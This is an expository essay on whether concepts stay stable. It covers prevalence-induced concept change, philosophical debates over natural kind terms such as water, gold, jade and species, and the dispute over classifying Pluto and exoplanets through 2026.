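Two further studies used more complex concepts. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and they called more of the intermediate faces threatening once threatening faces had become rare. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposed experiments. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and presenting it as a remedy for itching.

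All 342 participants in the seven studies were Harvard students, and they could choose between only two answers. Perhaps some were unsure about the middle of the range all along and came to resolve their doubts differently. Later work has also found limits to the effect. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies by Devine and colleagues in which the effect seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's. They also report that Levari later reduced or removed the effect by widening the range of the category that was becoming rare.

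This last result fits range-frequency theory, an older account in which people judge a thing partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among the things they have seen. Suppose that dots run from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), that a dot's score is the average of these two measures, and that people call a dot blue when its score exceeds 0.5. At first, a dot at 40 lies 0.4 of the way along the range and is bluer than 40% of the dots, so it scores 0.4. If only 6% of dots then come from the blue half, the dot at 40 is bluer than about 75% of the dots, so its score rises to about 0.58 and people call it blue. If the rare blue dots now extend as far as 200, the dot at 40 lies only 0.2 of the way along the range, and its score falls back below 0.5.

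If this is the right explanation, "concept change" may be too strong a name. Albrecht and Spektor say it is still unclear whether people reorganise their categories lastingly or only react to what they have seen recently. Either possibility is a problem for the strict reading of the test. Either is also a problem for the first demand, agreement now, because two people who have recently seen different mixtures of cases can disagree about the same case. Knowing about the mixture does not prevent this, since the students who had been warned were still affected. But the disagreement should be confined to intermediate cases, because judgments of very blue and very purple dots hardly changed.

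Levari and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why words such as "aggression" have broadened over the decades, but an experiment with a few hundred trials is weak evidence about such a long-term change. They also point out that some concepts should shift as the available examples change. A shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. If "ripe" means something like "ripe compared with the other bananas available", the shopper has applied the same rule throughout to different bananas. The change in "blue" can't be defended that way. "Unethical" is harder to classify, because a reviewer might think it right to become stricter about the remaining proposals once the worst ones have disappeared.

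## Do words for natural kinds have boundaries fixed by nature?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and not only human interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, many people regard the chemical elements as the best examples. If people judge a new case differently because they have seen different cases before, they may need something outside themselves to settle the disagreement. For a word like "gold", the metal itself might settle it, since two people can disagree about whether a ring is gold while both accept that a chemist could find out.

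In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, Koslicki (2008) explains why philosophers believe in such groupings. If every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, we can reasonably expect the next piece to conduct it too. John Stuart Mill thought that white things, by contrast, have almost nothing in common except being white, so examining a thousand of them tells us little about the next one.

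In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "gold", "water" and "tiger" attach to natural kinds directly. They proposed that people introduce such a word using samples, and that it then applies to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody knows yet what that nature is. On the older view, speakers associate "tiger" with a description, perhaps of a cat-like, meat-eating animal with black stripes, and the word applies to whatever fits. But a robot could fit the description without being a tiger, and people could discover that they had been wrong about what tigers are like.

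### Twin Earth

Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

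Putnam then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs. Either of them would have called the other's liquid water, and Putnam holds that either would have been wrong. Oscar's word already applied only to H₂O, and his double's only to XYZ. What a word applies to therefore doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's mind. (Since a human body is mostly water, the two men can't be exact physical duplicates, but Putnam tells a similar story about aluminium and molybdenum pans that avoids this problem.)

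What makes the difference is the samples. Someone who points at a glass and says "This is water" is giving roughly this rule:

x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as most of what we call "water" around here.

If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker will withdraw the lesson. If it contains ordinary water, the rule applies even to liquids nobody has examined, though finding out whether one of them is the same liquid may take a lot of research.

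The two Oscars sort liquids in exactly the same way, so if a concept is what a person uses to sort things, they have the same concept but with different extensions. The rule also doesn't depend on what the speaker knows. In 1750, Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ water. If he had learned the chemistry, he should have changed his verdict, and so should everyone else on Earth. "Water" therefore fails the strict reading of the stability test, because people have to change a verdict, but it passes the weak reading if they all make the same change. On this account, they have corrected a mistake about water and kept the same concept.

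This depends on people being willing to make the correction. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold but that modern tests would show is not gold. A chemist could show Archimedes, say, that it melts at a different temperature from everything else he called gold. Putnam is confident that Archimedes would have agreed that it might not be gold, and would have concluded that it wasn't once he learned its structure. But Putnam admits he can't be certain how the ancient Greek word worked. If Archimedes had answered that he called anything yellow, soft and heavy enough gold, more chemistry would not have changed his mind.

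Most people also leave the sorting to experts. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he thought that his word "elm" still applied to elms because he relied on people who could. This division of labour helps a whole community agree about elms, but only if the experts agree with one another.

### Do people care about H₂O?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary speakers follow the rule Putnam describes. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked students to estimate how much H₂O there is in various liquids, some that people normally call water and some that they don't. If composition determines what people call water, the students should have given higher estimates for the liquids called water. But they thought tea is 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, according to Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*. Malt's other results suggested that people also consider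 what a liquid is for, where it is and where it came from.

A defender of Putnam can reply that tea is water with something in it, and that people name drinks after what they have added. This seems right, and it means that Malt's results count against the claim that composition explains everyday usage, but much less against the claim that composition determines what pure water is. Malt thought that "water" may have a strict sense that requires H₂O as well as a looser one that covers mixtures.

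Tobia and colleagues tested the Twin Earth case. They recruited 600 people online and used the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about a substance or animal whose inner nature differed from that of water, gold or tigers. Some read about a lookalike that matched the familiar kind in every observable way, and others about something that looked different too. They then chose whether to say that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately was not in another. For the lookalike of water, 54% chose the answer with two senses, 21% said that it was water, and 25% gave Putnam's answer, that it was not. For the lookalikes of gold and tigers, 26% and 37% gave Putnam's answer. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said that it was not water.

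People's answers also depended on the setting in which the question came up. In another experiment, 456 people read about a lookalike of water, gold or tigers. Some read about a university that had to supply the real thing for a science test. Others read about a town that required approval for certain uses of the real thing, such as making a pool of water at home. A third group read about no setting. People were more willing to count the lookalike as the real thing in the town than at the university. The researchers found a similar effect with genetically modified salmon, both online and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

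Tobia and colleagues think people have two separate criteria for natural kind words, one based on appearance and one on inner nature. Alternatively, people might combine appearance and inner nature on a single scale and find the Twin Earth liquid a borderline case. They might then say it is water in one sense and not in another, just as someone might say this of a man of middling height and "tall", without the word having two meanings. When people in a further experiment rated the two halves of the two-sense answer separately, they agreed only mildly with each, averaging 4.73 and 4.39 on a 1-to-7 scale. The single-scale explanation gets some support from *Reports from Twin Earth*, in which Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that people's judgments changed gradually with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones.

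Either way, the results are awkward for the weak reading. The story told participants that the liquid was not H₂O, and they still gave different answers. Only about half chose the answer that "water" has two senses, so they did not agree on that either. These were quick answers to a strange story, and longer discussion might have brought people closer to agreement, but it is hard to see what further chemical fact would have done so.

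### Jade, topaz and ruby

Chemists and mineralogists might still agree even if the public doesn't, but the philosopher Joseph LaPorte doubts that their agreement always comes from discovery. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, he argues that earlier usage left it vague whether whales were fish. Scientists, in his view, made "Whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining the words, rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

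One of his examples is jade. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, began to arrive from Burma. The two stones look much alike when polished. As Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* remarks, this put the Chinese in the position of visitors to Twin Earth, with a familiar-looking substance with a different inner structure. After some debate they decided that jadeite was jade, though on Putnam's account they should have refused to call it that.

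Kripke and Putnam could say that the word "jade" changed its meaning. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes another option, a version of their theory in which the first naming fixes what a word refers to, but later uses of the word for samples probably help to fix it too. After enough people had called jadeite "jade", the samples would have included both minerals. This explains how "jade" came to cover two minerals, but it also makes the boundary depend on what people chose to call the new stone.

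Everyone who knows the mineralogy can now agree that jadeite is a kind of jade, but this doesn't show that "jade" passes the weak reading. The agreement is like that of Wilson's islanders about aeroplanes. People in a second China with the same stones and the same knowledge could have reserved the old word for nephrite and agreed among themselves just as well.

Gem names also do not consistently follow mineral structure. "Topaz" originally applied only to yellow stones, but people extended it when they found blue stones of basically the same composition. "Ruby", by contrast, still applies only to red corundum, and blue corundum is called sapphire. A defender of Putnam could say that "topaz" was a natural-kind word from the start and "ruby" was a word for stones of a certain colour. That may be right, but before the blue stones turned up, it would have been difficult to tell which was which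 from the way people used the words.

In *Do we need two notions of natural kind…?*, Longy points out that "jade" had all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s, and argues that the existing explanations of what happened next, including LaPorte's, are unsatisfactory. She proposes distinguishing scientific natural kinds from common ones. If jade is a common kind and jadeite and nephrite are scientific kinds, scientific structure need not decide what counts as jade. *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical paper with the same title as Malt's, also questions whether everyday kinds match chemical ones as closely as philosophers have assumed.

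### One element or several?

Chemical elements are a harder test for LaPorte's view than categories people invented for jewellery. Chemists now identify an element by its atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. Atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons and so different weights, and these variants are called isotopes. When the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote about them in 1913, nobody had yet discovered the neutron. He knew only that some products of radioactive decay had different atomic weights but that no chemical method could separate them. By his count, ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances.

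In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Schloeder uses lead to show the choice chemists faced about what to count as the same element. Lead's standard atomic weight was then 207.1, but the calculated weight of the stable substance that radium eventually turns into was 206.0. Soddy predicted that this substance would be inseparable from lead and thought it should count as lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that happened to be inseparable from lead. Chemists used both descriptions for about a decade, often interchangeably, until "isotopes of an element" prevailed in the 1920s.

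Nobody was mistaken about the samples here. The question was which of two relations counts as being the same substance:

- x and y have the same atomic number;
- x and y have the same atomic number and the same atomic weight.

Both relations are exact and concern the inner structure of the atoms, but pointing at a lump of lead does not determine which one is meant. The philosopher Jussi Haukioja makes a related point about water. Even if water is whatever is the same substance as the samples, as a theory of reference may imply, and chemists find that the samples are H₂O, it is a further assumption that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Putnam later moved away from Kripke's claims about essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without them he could no longer support his own verdict on Twin Earth.

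Schloeder goes further and argues that in 1913 there was no fact about whether the product of radium was lead. If "lead" had already referred to everything with 82 protons, there would have been such a fact, and scientists should have tried to discover it. Schloeder finds no sign in publications of the time that anyone argued about what "lead" really meant. Chemists seem to have chosen whichever terms they found convenient, and it would be odd to accuse them of neglecting the facts.

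This argument relies heavily on chemists' silence about the meaning of "lead", but they may not have discussed it because the answer that suited their work was also the correct one. The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry has defended a view of this kind. Chemists used the names of elements to explain how substances react. An atom's reactions depend on how its electrons are arranged, which is determined by the charge of the nucleus and so by the number of protons, or atomic number. Weight makes very little difference to how most elements react. On this view, the names already referred to elements with particular atomic numbers before anyone had heard of protons, and chemists in the 1920s recognised this.

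Schloeder replies that chemists could have chosen differently. They would now say that Soddy had discovered several elements in a single place in the periodic table, and no experiment would contradict them. This is true, but it doesn't show that the two outcomes were equally likely. Chemists had used both reactions and atomic weight to identify elements, much as people had once used both egg and pregnancy to identify a mother. When chemists found substances that reacted alike but differed in atomic weight, they gave up weight with little resistance. This suggests that most of them had treated weight only as a sign of which element they had.

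The reply is weakest for hydrogen, since an atom of its isotope deuterium weighs about twice as much as an ordinary hydrogen atom. Water made with deuterium boils at 101.4°C and is poisonous to animals in large amounts. Chemists still count deuterium as hydrogen, but someone who mainly wanted to keep fish alive might have chosen not to. Nuclear reactor engineers also care a great deal about which isotope of uranium is in the fuel. Hendry's argument supports classifying elements by atomic number for people who want to explain chemical reactions, as chemists mostly have.

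### Is a whale a fish?

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide one of LaPorte's questions, whether whales are fish. State law required fish oil to be inspected, and an inspector named James Maurice sued Samuel Judd for a penalty over three uninspected casks of whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill testified that a whale is not a fish. The jury found for Maurice anyway, and the legislature soon changed the law to exempt whale oil. The historian D. Graham Burnett tells the story in *Trying Leviathan* (2007).

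On Putnam's account, the jurors were probably just wrong, because whales lack whatever inner nature trout and cod share. But it is difficult to say what that nature is. Many biologists now want a group to consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Any such group that contains both sharks and trout also contains whales and humans, because some descendants of early fish moved onto land and some of those returned to the sea. By this rule, either whales are fish or biologists should not recognise fish as a group. Classifying whales as mammals and not fish therefore involves a decision to keep using "fish" in a way that ancestry alone does not justify.

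Classifying guinea pigs involves both discovery and decision. In the 1990s some biologists reported that guinea pigs were more distantly related to mice and rats than some non-rodents were, and concluded that guinea pigs were not rodents. LaPorte argues that biologists could equally have kept guinea pigs as rodents and counted primates as rodents too, or kept the traditional group and stopped treating it as a unit of ancestry. Schloeder notes that biologists now classify guinea pigs as rodents again. How closely guinea pigs are related to mice is a matter of fact, and biologists can get it wrong. They face a choice about what to count as a rodent only when the facts about ancestry do not fit the traditional group.

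Species have no obvious equivalent of atomic number. Tigers differ from one another genetically, and each generation differs slightly from the last. Slater's *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds* describes how philosophers of biology lost patience with attempts to find an essence for each species. One defender of essences, T. E. Wilkerson, accepted that most species are therefore not natural kinds, and that a true kind might be much narrower than a species and have only one member. This keeps the theory, but the theory no longer covers "tiger", one of the words it was supposed to explain.

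The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. Tigers have stripes, sharp teeth and a certain way of hunting because they share ancestors, breed with one another and face similar conditions. No single property is necessary, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd's account resembles prototype theory, which concerns the features people weigh when they sort things, but it also requires a real process behind those features. A lifelike robot tiger has many of the features, but it is not a tiger on Boyd's account because that process did not produce it.

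Boyd's account explains why a biologist who has studied some tigers can predict a good deal about others. It does not supply a sharp boundary, because a lion-tiger hybrid has some properties from each cluster. Similarity can also be a poor guide to which animals belong together. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, discusses deep-sea anglerfish, whose males and females look very different. They belong to one species because they reproduce together.

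Biologists also disagree about which process should define a species. Some group organisms by whether they can interbreed, others by shared ancestry, and others by their place in an ecosystem. The interbreeding test does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, and different criteria can divide the same animals into different numbers of species. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and John Dupré concluded that there is no single correct way to divide organisms into species, a position called pluralism. Ghiselin and Hull argued instead that a species is a single scattered thing, like a branch of a family tree, and that each organism is a part of it rather than a member of a kind. Koslicki thinks their arguments do not rule out treating species as kinds, provided that kinds need not have essences.

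Magnus supports a broader pluralism. He calls a category a natural kind for a domain if science in that domain cannot succeed without it. A pig is a collection of molecules to a biochemist and a collection of cells to a biologist, and neither description is more natural than the other. He treats planets the same way. On this view, people can disagree about how to classify a thing even when each classification follows a real division in the world. They could still agree on how to classify it for a given purpose, so "species defined by interbreeding" might be fairly stable even if "species" is not. But someone who asks how many species of giraffe there are may not have any such purpose in mind.

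### Why gold does well

Gold has only one stable isotope, so practically every gold atom found in nature has the same atomic number and the same weight. A chemist who identified elements by atomic number and one who also required the same weight would agree about every gold ring. They would disagree about lead because it has several stable isotopes, not because people use the word differently.

The two chemists would disagree about gold only if someone made a new isotope. Physicists have made such isotopes since the 1930s. Gold-198 has the chemical properties of ordinary gold but gives off radiation, and half of any sample turns into mercury in less than three days. It is close to the radiating substance Waismann imagined. Chemists call it gold, and there seems to have been no serious dispute. By then they had a rule that covered the case, whether they had discovered or chosen it.

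For people who defer to chemists, "gold" comes close to passing the weak reading, and so do the names of the other elements. The boundaries of these words depend largely on the samples and the structure of atoms, but also on people sharing an interest in chemical behaviour. Chemists largely shared that interest, so other chemists starting from the same samples would probably have ended up with atomic number too. No comparable shared interest would have led a second China to accept jadeite as jade, and biologists with different purposes can go on dividing species differently. Kripke and Putnam's theory explains how people can be wrong about gold for centuries while still talking about gold. It does not specify which kind of sameness they must care about, and people who care about different kinds can know all the same facts about a sample and still disagree about what it is.

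## What does the reclassification of Pluto show?

Chemists kept calling gold-198 "gold" with little argument, but astronomers disagreed more about whether Pluto is a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming objects in the sky, adopted a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out, and some scientists still reject that definition. Both sides accept the same figures for Pluto's size, mass and orbit, so the case is a good test of whether people who share the facts will come to share a concept.

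### From Ceres to Eris

The word "planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer" and originally meant a point of light that moved against the fixed stars. Astronomers counted Earth as a planet only once they accepted that it goes around the Sun. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter, where a numerical rule about the spacing of the planets suggested that one was missing. According to Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, astronomers welcomed Ceres as the missing planet. A year later Heinrich Olbers found Pallas at almost the same distance from the Sun, and William Herschel proposed calling such small bodies "asteroids". Textbooks still listed Ceres, Pallas and two others as planets for about four decades. By 1851 astronomers knew of fifteen asteroids and had begun to number them in order of discovery, which Soter takes as the point when they stopped treating asteroids as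 planets.

Pluto's history was similar. Percival Lowell thought that irregularities in the orbit of Uranus pointed to an unknown planet, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto while searching for it. The irregularities turned out to be errors in the observations. Astronomers first thought that Pluto was about as large as Earth, but their estimates kept shrinking, and it has only about 0.2% of Earth's mass.

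Pluto also has a tilted, elongated orbit that crosses Neptune's. It stayed on the list of planets as long as it was the only known object of its kind. In 1992 David Jewitt and Jane Luu found another small icy body beyond Neptune, and astronomers soon found hundreds more in the same region, the Kuiper Belt. In 2005 Mike Brown's team announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body with about 27% more mass than Pluto. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

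The IAU also had a bureaucratic reason to decide. It had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for naming planets, as Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, explain, and its leaders thought that they had to decide which Eris was before they could settle its name. On 24 August 2006, at a meeting in Prague, it resolved that a planet is a celestial body that

- orbits the Sun,
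- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it became a "dwarf planet", as did Eris and Ceres. A dwarf planet does not count as a planet under this definition. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, puts the number of voters at 411, while other accounts give 424. Within five days of the decision, more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against it.

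### A gap in the Solar System

No planet can clear its neighbourhood completely. Asteroids keep drifting across planets' orbits, and thousands share Jupiter's. *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (Margot, 2015) interprets the clearing requirement to mean that a planet must dominate its surroundings. Neptune, for example, has not removed Pluto from its path, but it has 8,600 times Pluto's mass, and its gravity keeps Pluto in an orbit where the two never collide.

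Soter measures dominance by dividing a body's mass M by the total mass m of the other bodies that share its orbital zone:

μ = M / m.

He counts a body as a planet if μ is greater than 100. Earth scores about 1.7 million, and Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, 5,100. Ceres has about a quarter of the mass of the asteroid belt, so it scores ¼ ÷ ¾, or 0.33. Pluto has about 7% of the mass of the Kuiper Belt and scores about 0.08. Because no known body orbiting the Sun has a score between those of Ceres and Mars, a cutoff of 10 or 1,000 would give the same eight planets.

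The gap between Ceres and Mars is about four orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten thousand. Alan Stern and Harold Levison had already found a gap of five orders of magnitude in 2002, using a measure of how well a body scatters its neighbours over roughly the age of the universe. They called the bodies above the gap "überplanets" and those below it "unterplanets". Stern later became one of the best-known critics of the IAU's definition.

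Soter's measure requires a count of a body's neighbours, which astronomers cannot make around distant stars. Margot instead calculates whether a body has enough mass to clear its zone within its star's lifetime. Whenever a small object passes a planet, the planet's gravity changes the energy of the object's orbit a little, up or down at random. With random steps like these, covering ten times the distance takes a hundred times as many steps. The size of each step is proportional to the planet's mass M. A heavier planet also has a wider zone to clear, but the width grows only with M^(1/3). The number of orbits that clearing takes is therefore proportional to

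(M^(1/3) / M)² = M^(−4/3).

At distance a from the star, each orbit takes a time proportional to a^(3/2), so the total time is proportional to M^(−4/3) × a^(3/2). Setting this equal to the star's lifetime gives a minimum mass proportional to a^(9/8). For a star like the Sun, the condition is

M ≥ 0.0012 × a^(9/8),

where M is in Earth masses and a is in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun.

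Earth has about 810 times the mass it needs to clear its orbit. Pluto is 39.5 times as far from the Sun, where the threshold is about 0.075 Earth masses, and its mass of 0.0022 Earth masses is only about 3% of that. Mercury, at 0.055 Earth masses, passes easily in its own orbit but would fail in Pluto's, while Mars, at 0.107, would just pass there. Pluto would pass in Earth's orbit, with nearly twice the mass needed.

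Stern objects to this dependence on location. He told Pearson that even Earth would stop being a planet in the outer Solar System, which he considers crazy. But by Margot's formula, Earth would still exceed the threshold by a factor of 13 in Pluto's orbit, and would fail only at about 400 times its present distance from the Sun. Stern's objection is stronger against Soter's measure. The Kuiper Belt has a mass of about 0.03 Earths, so Earth would at first fail there, with a score of about 33. By Margot's formula for clearing time, Earth would need about 300 million years to clear its zone, after which it would presumably pass Soter's test too. The two measures classify every known body orbiting the Sun the same way, but they can classify a hypothetical one differently.

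Other classifications also depend on location. Jupiter's moon Ganymede is larger than Mercury, and it is a moon only because it orbits Jupiter. Margot adds that molten rock is called magma below ground and lava above it. So depending on location isn't a defect in itself, though it may be inconvenient for someone who studies what these bodies are made of.

It is less certain that the gap exists around other stars. Margot applied his formula to about 5,450 confirmed and candidate exoplanets, and all passed. But he acknowledges that none may have failed because small bodies far from their stars are hard to detect. If astronomers find many bodies near the threshold, the boundary will look more like a human choice.

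### Moons as planets

Stern and some other planetary scientists prefer a geophysical definition. On this view, a planet is any object in space with enough mass for gravity to make it round but too little for nuclear fusion, regardless of what it orbits. The Solar System would then have more than a hundred planets, including Pluto, Eris, Ceres and Earth's Moon.

Metzger and colleagues, who include Stern, argue that this is closer to what astronomers used to mean. After studying the literature for five years, they concluded that astronomers of the Copernican Revolution counted moons as planets because they shared geological features, and that later astronomers kept teaching this until the 1920s. In their account, the idea that moons are not planets came from the public in the early 1800s, who wanted an orderly solar system with few planets. Astronomers adopted it between about 1910 and 1955,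 when they had little interest in planets. Planetary scientists started calling moons planets again from about 1960, as spacecraft began sending back detailed data.

Researchers also disagree about when astronomers stopped considering asteroids planets. Soter dates the change to about 1851, but Metzger's team found that astronomers still considered asteroids planets, though "minor" ones, well into the twentieth century. This usage is hard to interpret, because people can say "minor planet" without meaning that the thing is a planet, just as they now say "dwarf planet". Science News Explores' *Pluto is no longer a planet* cites a 1951 magazine article that put the number of known planets in the thousands, which is better evidence because the article used the plain word "planets". If Metzger and colleagues are even partly right, the IAU can't defend its definition simply as the traditional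 one.

But old usage doesn't determine which concept scientists should use now. Metzger and colleagues' argument from usefulness is better. Someone who wants to understand Pluto's mountains and glaciers may learn more from a large icy moon than from a list of what shares Pluto's orbit. The team compares "planet" with "fruit", which includes green beans for botanists but not for the general public. Both uses are fine for their purposes, but a botanist would not adopt the public's.

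The geophysical concept has a less natural lower boundary than the IAU's. Soter notes that the rocky asteroid Vesta, 538 km across, is clearly not a sphere, whereas Saturn's icy moon Mimas, 395 km across, looks round. Russell (2025), in *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites*, proposes a single minimum of 5 × 10²⁰ kg for all materials. This minimum separates Orcus and Salacia, two Kuiper Belt bodies whose masses may differ by only about a tenth. By contrast, Mars scores more than a thousand times as high as Ceres on Margot's measure. The geophysical concept is therefore vaguer, but as the example of "tall" showed, a vague concept can still be stable if people agree about which cases are unclear.

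### Discovery or decision?

Slater, in *Pluto and the Platypus*, disagrees with astronomers who say they discovered that Pluto is not a planet. Slater argues that the discoveries behind the vote were about Pluto's neighbours, and that astronomers could have responded by calling the neighbours planets too. Some astronomers wanted to do this, and Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, reports that some of the proposals before the IAU would have raised the number of planets to as many as 14.

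Slater compares Pluto with the platypus, which lays eggs and has a bill but also has fur and produces milk. Naturalists eventually placed it among the mammals instead of giving it a class of its own. He thinks scientists follow a rule of avoiding "lonely categories", and that this rule also kept Pluto among the planets while there was nowhere else to put it. The Kuiper Belt gave astronomers an alternative, but they did not have to use it. If zoologists discovered several close relatives of the elephant, they would still classify elephants as mammals.

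Slater also imagines that astronomers had found Pluto fifty years later and known from the start how small it was, and he thinks they would still have called it a planet. They might not have done so if they had found the rest of the Kuiper Belt first, much as Wilson's islanders would not have called aeroplanes birds if they had first found one on the ground. Unlike the islanders, though, the astronomers later reversed their first answer.

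Slater thinks the decision was not arbitrary either, because people can argue about which rules of classification serve the purposes of a science. One plausible rule is to classify things by properties that don't easily change. Slater thinks the IAU's third condition does poorly by this rule, because Earth would stop being a planet if a stray body crowded its orbit. This is a problem for Soter's measure, which depends on what is in the zone now, but much less of a problem for Margot's, which depends only on whether a body has enough mass to clear its zone.

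Magnus gives the facts a larger role. He considers the IAU's category a natural kind for the study of solar systems, because astronomers need it to explain how these systems are arranged. Jupiter's gravity, for example, explains why thousands of asteroids cluster around two points on its orbit, 60 degrees ahead of it and 60 degrees behind. Magnus accepts that dwarf planets may be a natural kind too, and that astronomers could have used "planet" for both groups. But he thinks they could not have kept the familiar nine, because any scientifically useful group that includes Mars, Jupiter and Pluto also includes Eris and Ceres.

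Astronomers could keep nine planets by counting only bodies orbiting the Sun that are at least as wide as Pluto, since Eris turned out to be slightly narrower, though more massive. But nothing of scientific interest is known to change at that width. The facts seem to count against the old list, though they leave astronomers to choose between eight planets and many more.

Mauro Murzi disagrees with Magnus and concludes that "planet", as the IAU defines it, is not a natural kind. This may be partly a disagreement about what natural kinds are. Magnus grants that planets have no common composition and that no basic law of nature applies specially to them, so on many theories they would not be a natural kind. Brusse argues in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage* that what looked like one concept was two or more, each with its own scientific use. This seems the best description of the dispute,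 since a scientist who studies orbits and one who studies surfaces can both be right about which grouping helps them.

"Planet" fails the strict reading of the stability test. Astronomers changed their verdict on Pluto after learning more, as they had with Ceres. On the weak reading, such changes don't matter if everyone eventually makes the same ones. But in 2015, Stern's New Horizons mission reached Pluto and revealed a complex world. Scientists learned a great deal about Pluto, but they still disagreed about whether it is a planet.

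The concept of a planet probably fails the weak reading too, at least while scientists with different purposes use the same word. The two sides may still know too little to agree, perhaps about how planetary systems form. But each side already knows which bodies the other's rule includes and why, and it is hard to think of a finding that would persuade Stern that orbits should matter or Brown that they shouldn't.

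### Twenty years later

In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he supported "Make Pluto a Planet Again". One of his reasons was that Tombaugh, an American, should get the credit he deserved, but that has no bearing on either concept. Brown told Pearson that the geophysical definition was an excuse to reinstate Pluto and that nobody had discussed it before the vote. The second claim is not quite right, because Stern and Levison had suggested roundness as the lower limit for a planet in 2002, according to Soter's paper.

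The two sides still disagreed in August 2026, twenty years after the vote. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne told Cooper that Pluto and the other dwarf planets are all planets, though he accepted that the debate is partly semantic. The astrophysicist Alice Zurlo accepts the IAU's decision, but she said in National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) that Pluto "will always be a planet to me". She seems to have kept the concept she learned at school alongside the official one.

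Astronomers already have precise rules for what counts as a planet, including Margot's formula and Russell's minimum mass, but they don't agree on which one to adopt. Yet Margot told the magazine, "We know what a triangle is," and said he was surprised that astronomers still had no precise definition of a planet.

The 2006 definition also requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so it does not apply to the roughly 6,000 known exoplanets. The IAU adopted a working definition for these in 2018. According to National Geographic, an exoplanet must orbit a star, the remnant of a star, or a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass). It must have less than 13 times Jupiter's mass, have at most 1/25 of the mass of the object it orbits, and be able to clear its surroundings. A body can begin to fuse deuterium at roughly 13 Jupiter masses.

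### A planet, a moon or neither

In July 2026 astronomers reported an object that is hard to classify even with these rules. It has a minimum mass of about 0.9 Jupiters and orbits a brown dwarf about every 170 days. The brown dwarf, which has at least 30 times Jupiter's mass, orbits the star CD-35 2722 about once every 5,000 years. The astronomers inferred the object's existence from a wobble in the brown dwarf's motion. *New 'exomoon' detection challenges cosmic labels*, the European Southern Observatory's announcement, still includes the words "if confirmed".

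Kevin Hoy, who led the research, said that the body's position in the system made the team want to call it a moon (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Moon or Planet?*, 2026). But it orbits a brown dwarf, not a planet, so the researchers doubted that "exomoon" was the right word (Nature Asia, 2026). They called it an "exosatellite" and asked for a clear classification system. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, thinks it is straightforwardly a planet.

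An expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *What could be the first exomoon orbiting a brown dwarf* reached the same conclusion from the 2018 definition. The brown dwarf has too much mass to be a planet, so the body orbiting it is an exoplanet, not a moon. Stern's definition would also make it a planet, whatever it orbits. Margot's 2015 proposal would exclude it, because he did not count bodies orbiting brown dwarfs as planets.

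The 2018 definition may not settle the matter either. Physics World gives the body's mass as about 2.5% of the brown dwarf's, which is below the definition's 4% limit. But astronomers can calculate only a minimum mass from the wobble, because they can measure only motion towards or away from Earth. If the true mass is more than 1.6 times the minimum, the body exceeds the limit and is not an exoplanet under that definition. A better measurement could settle this for people who accept the 4% limit.

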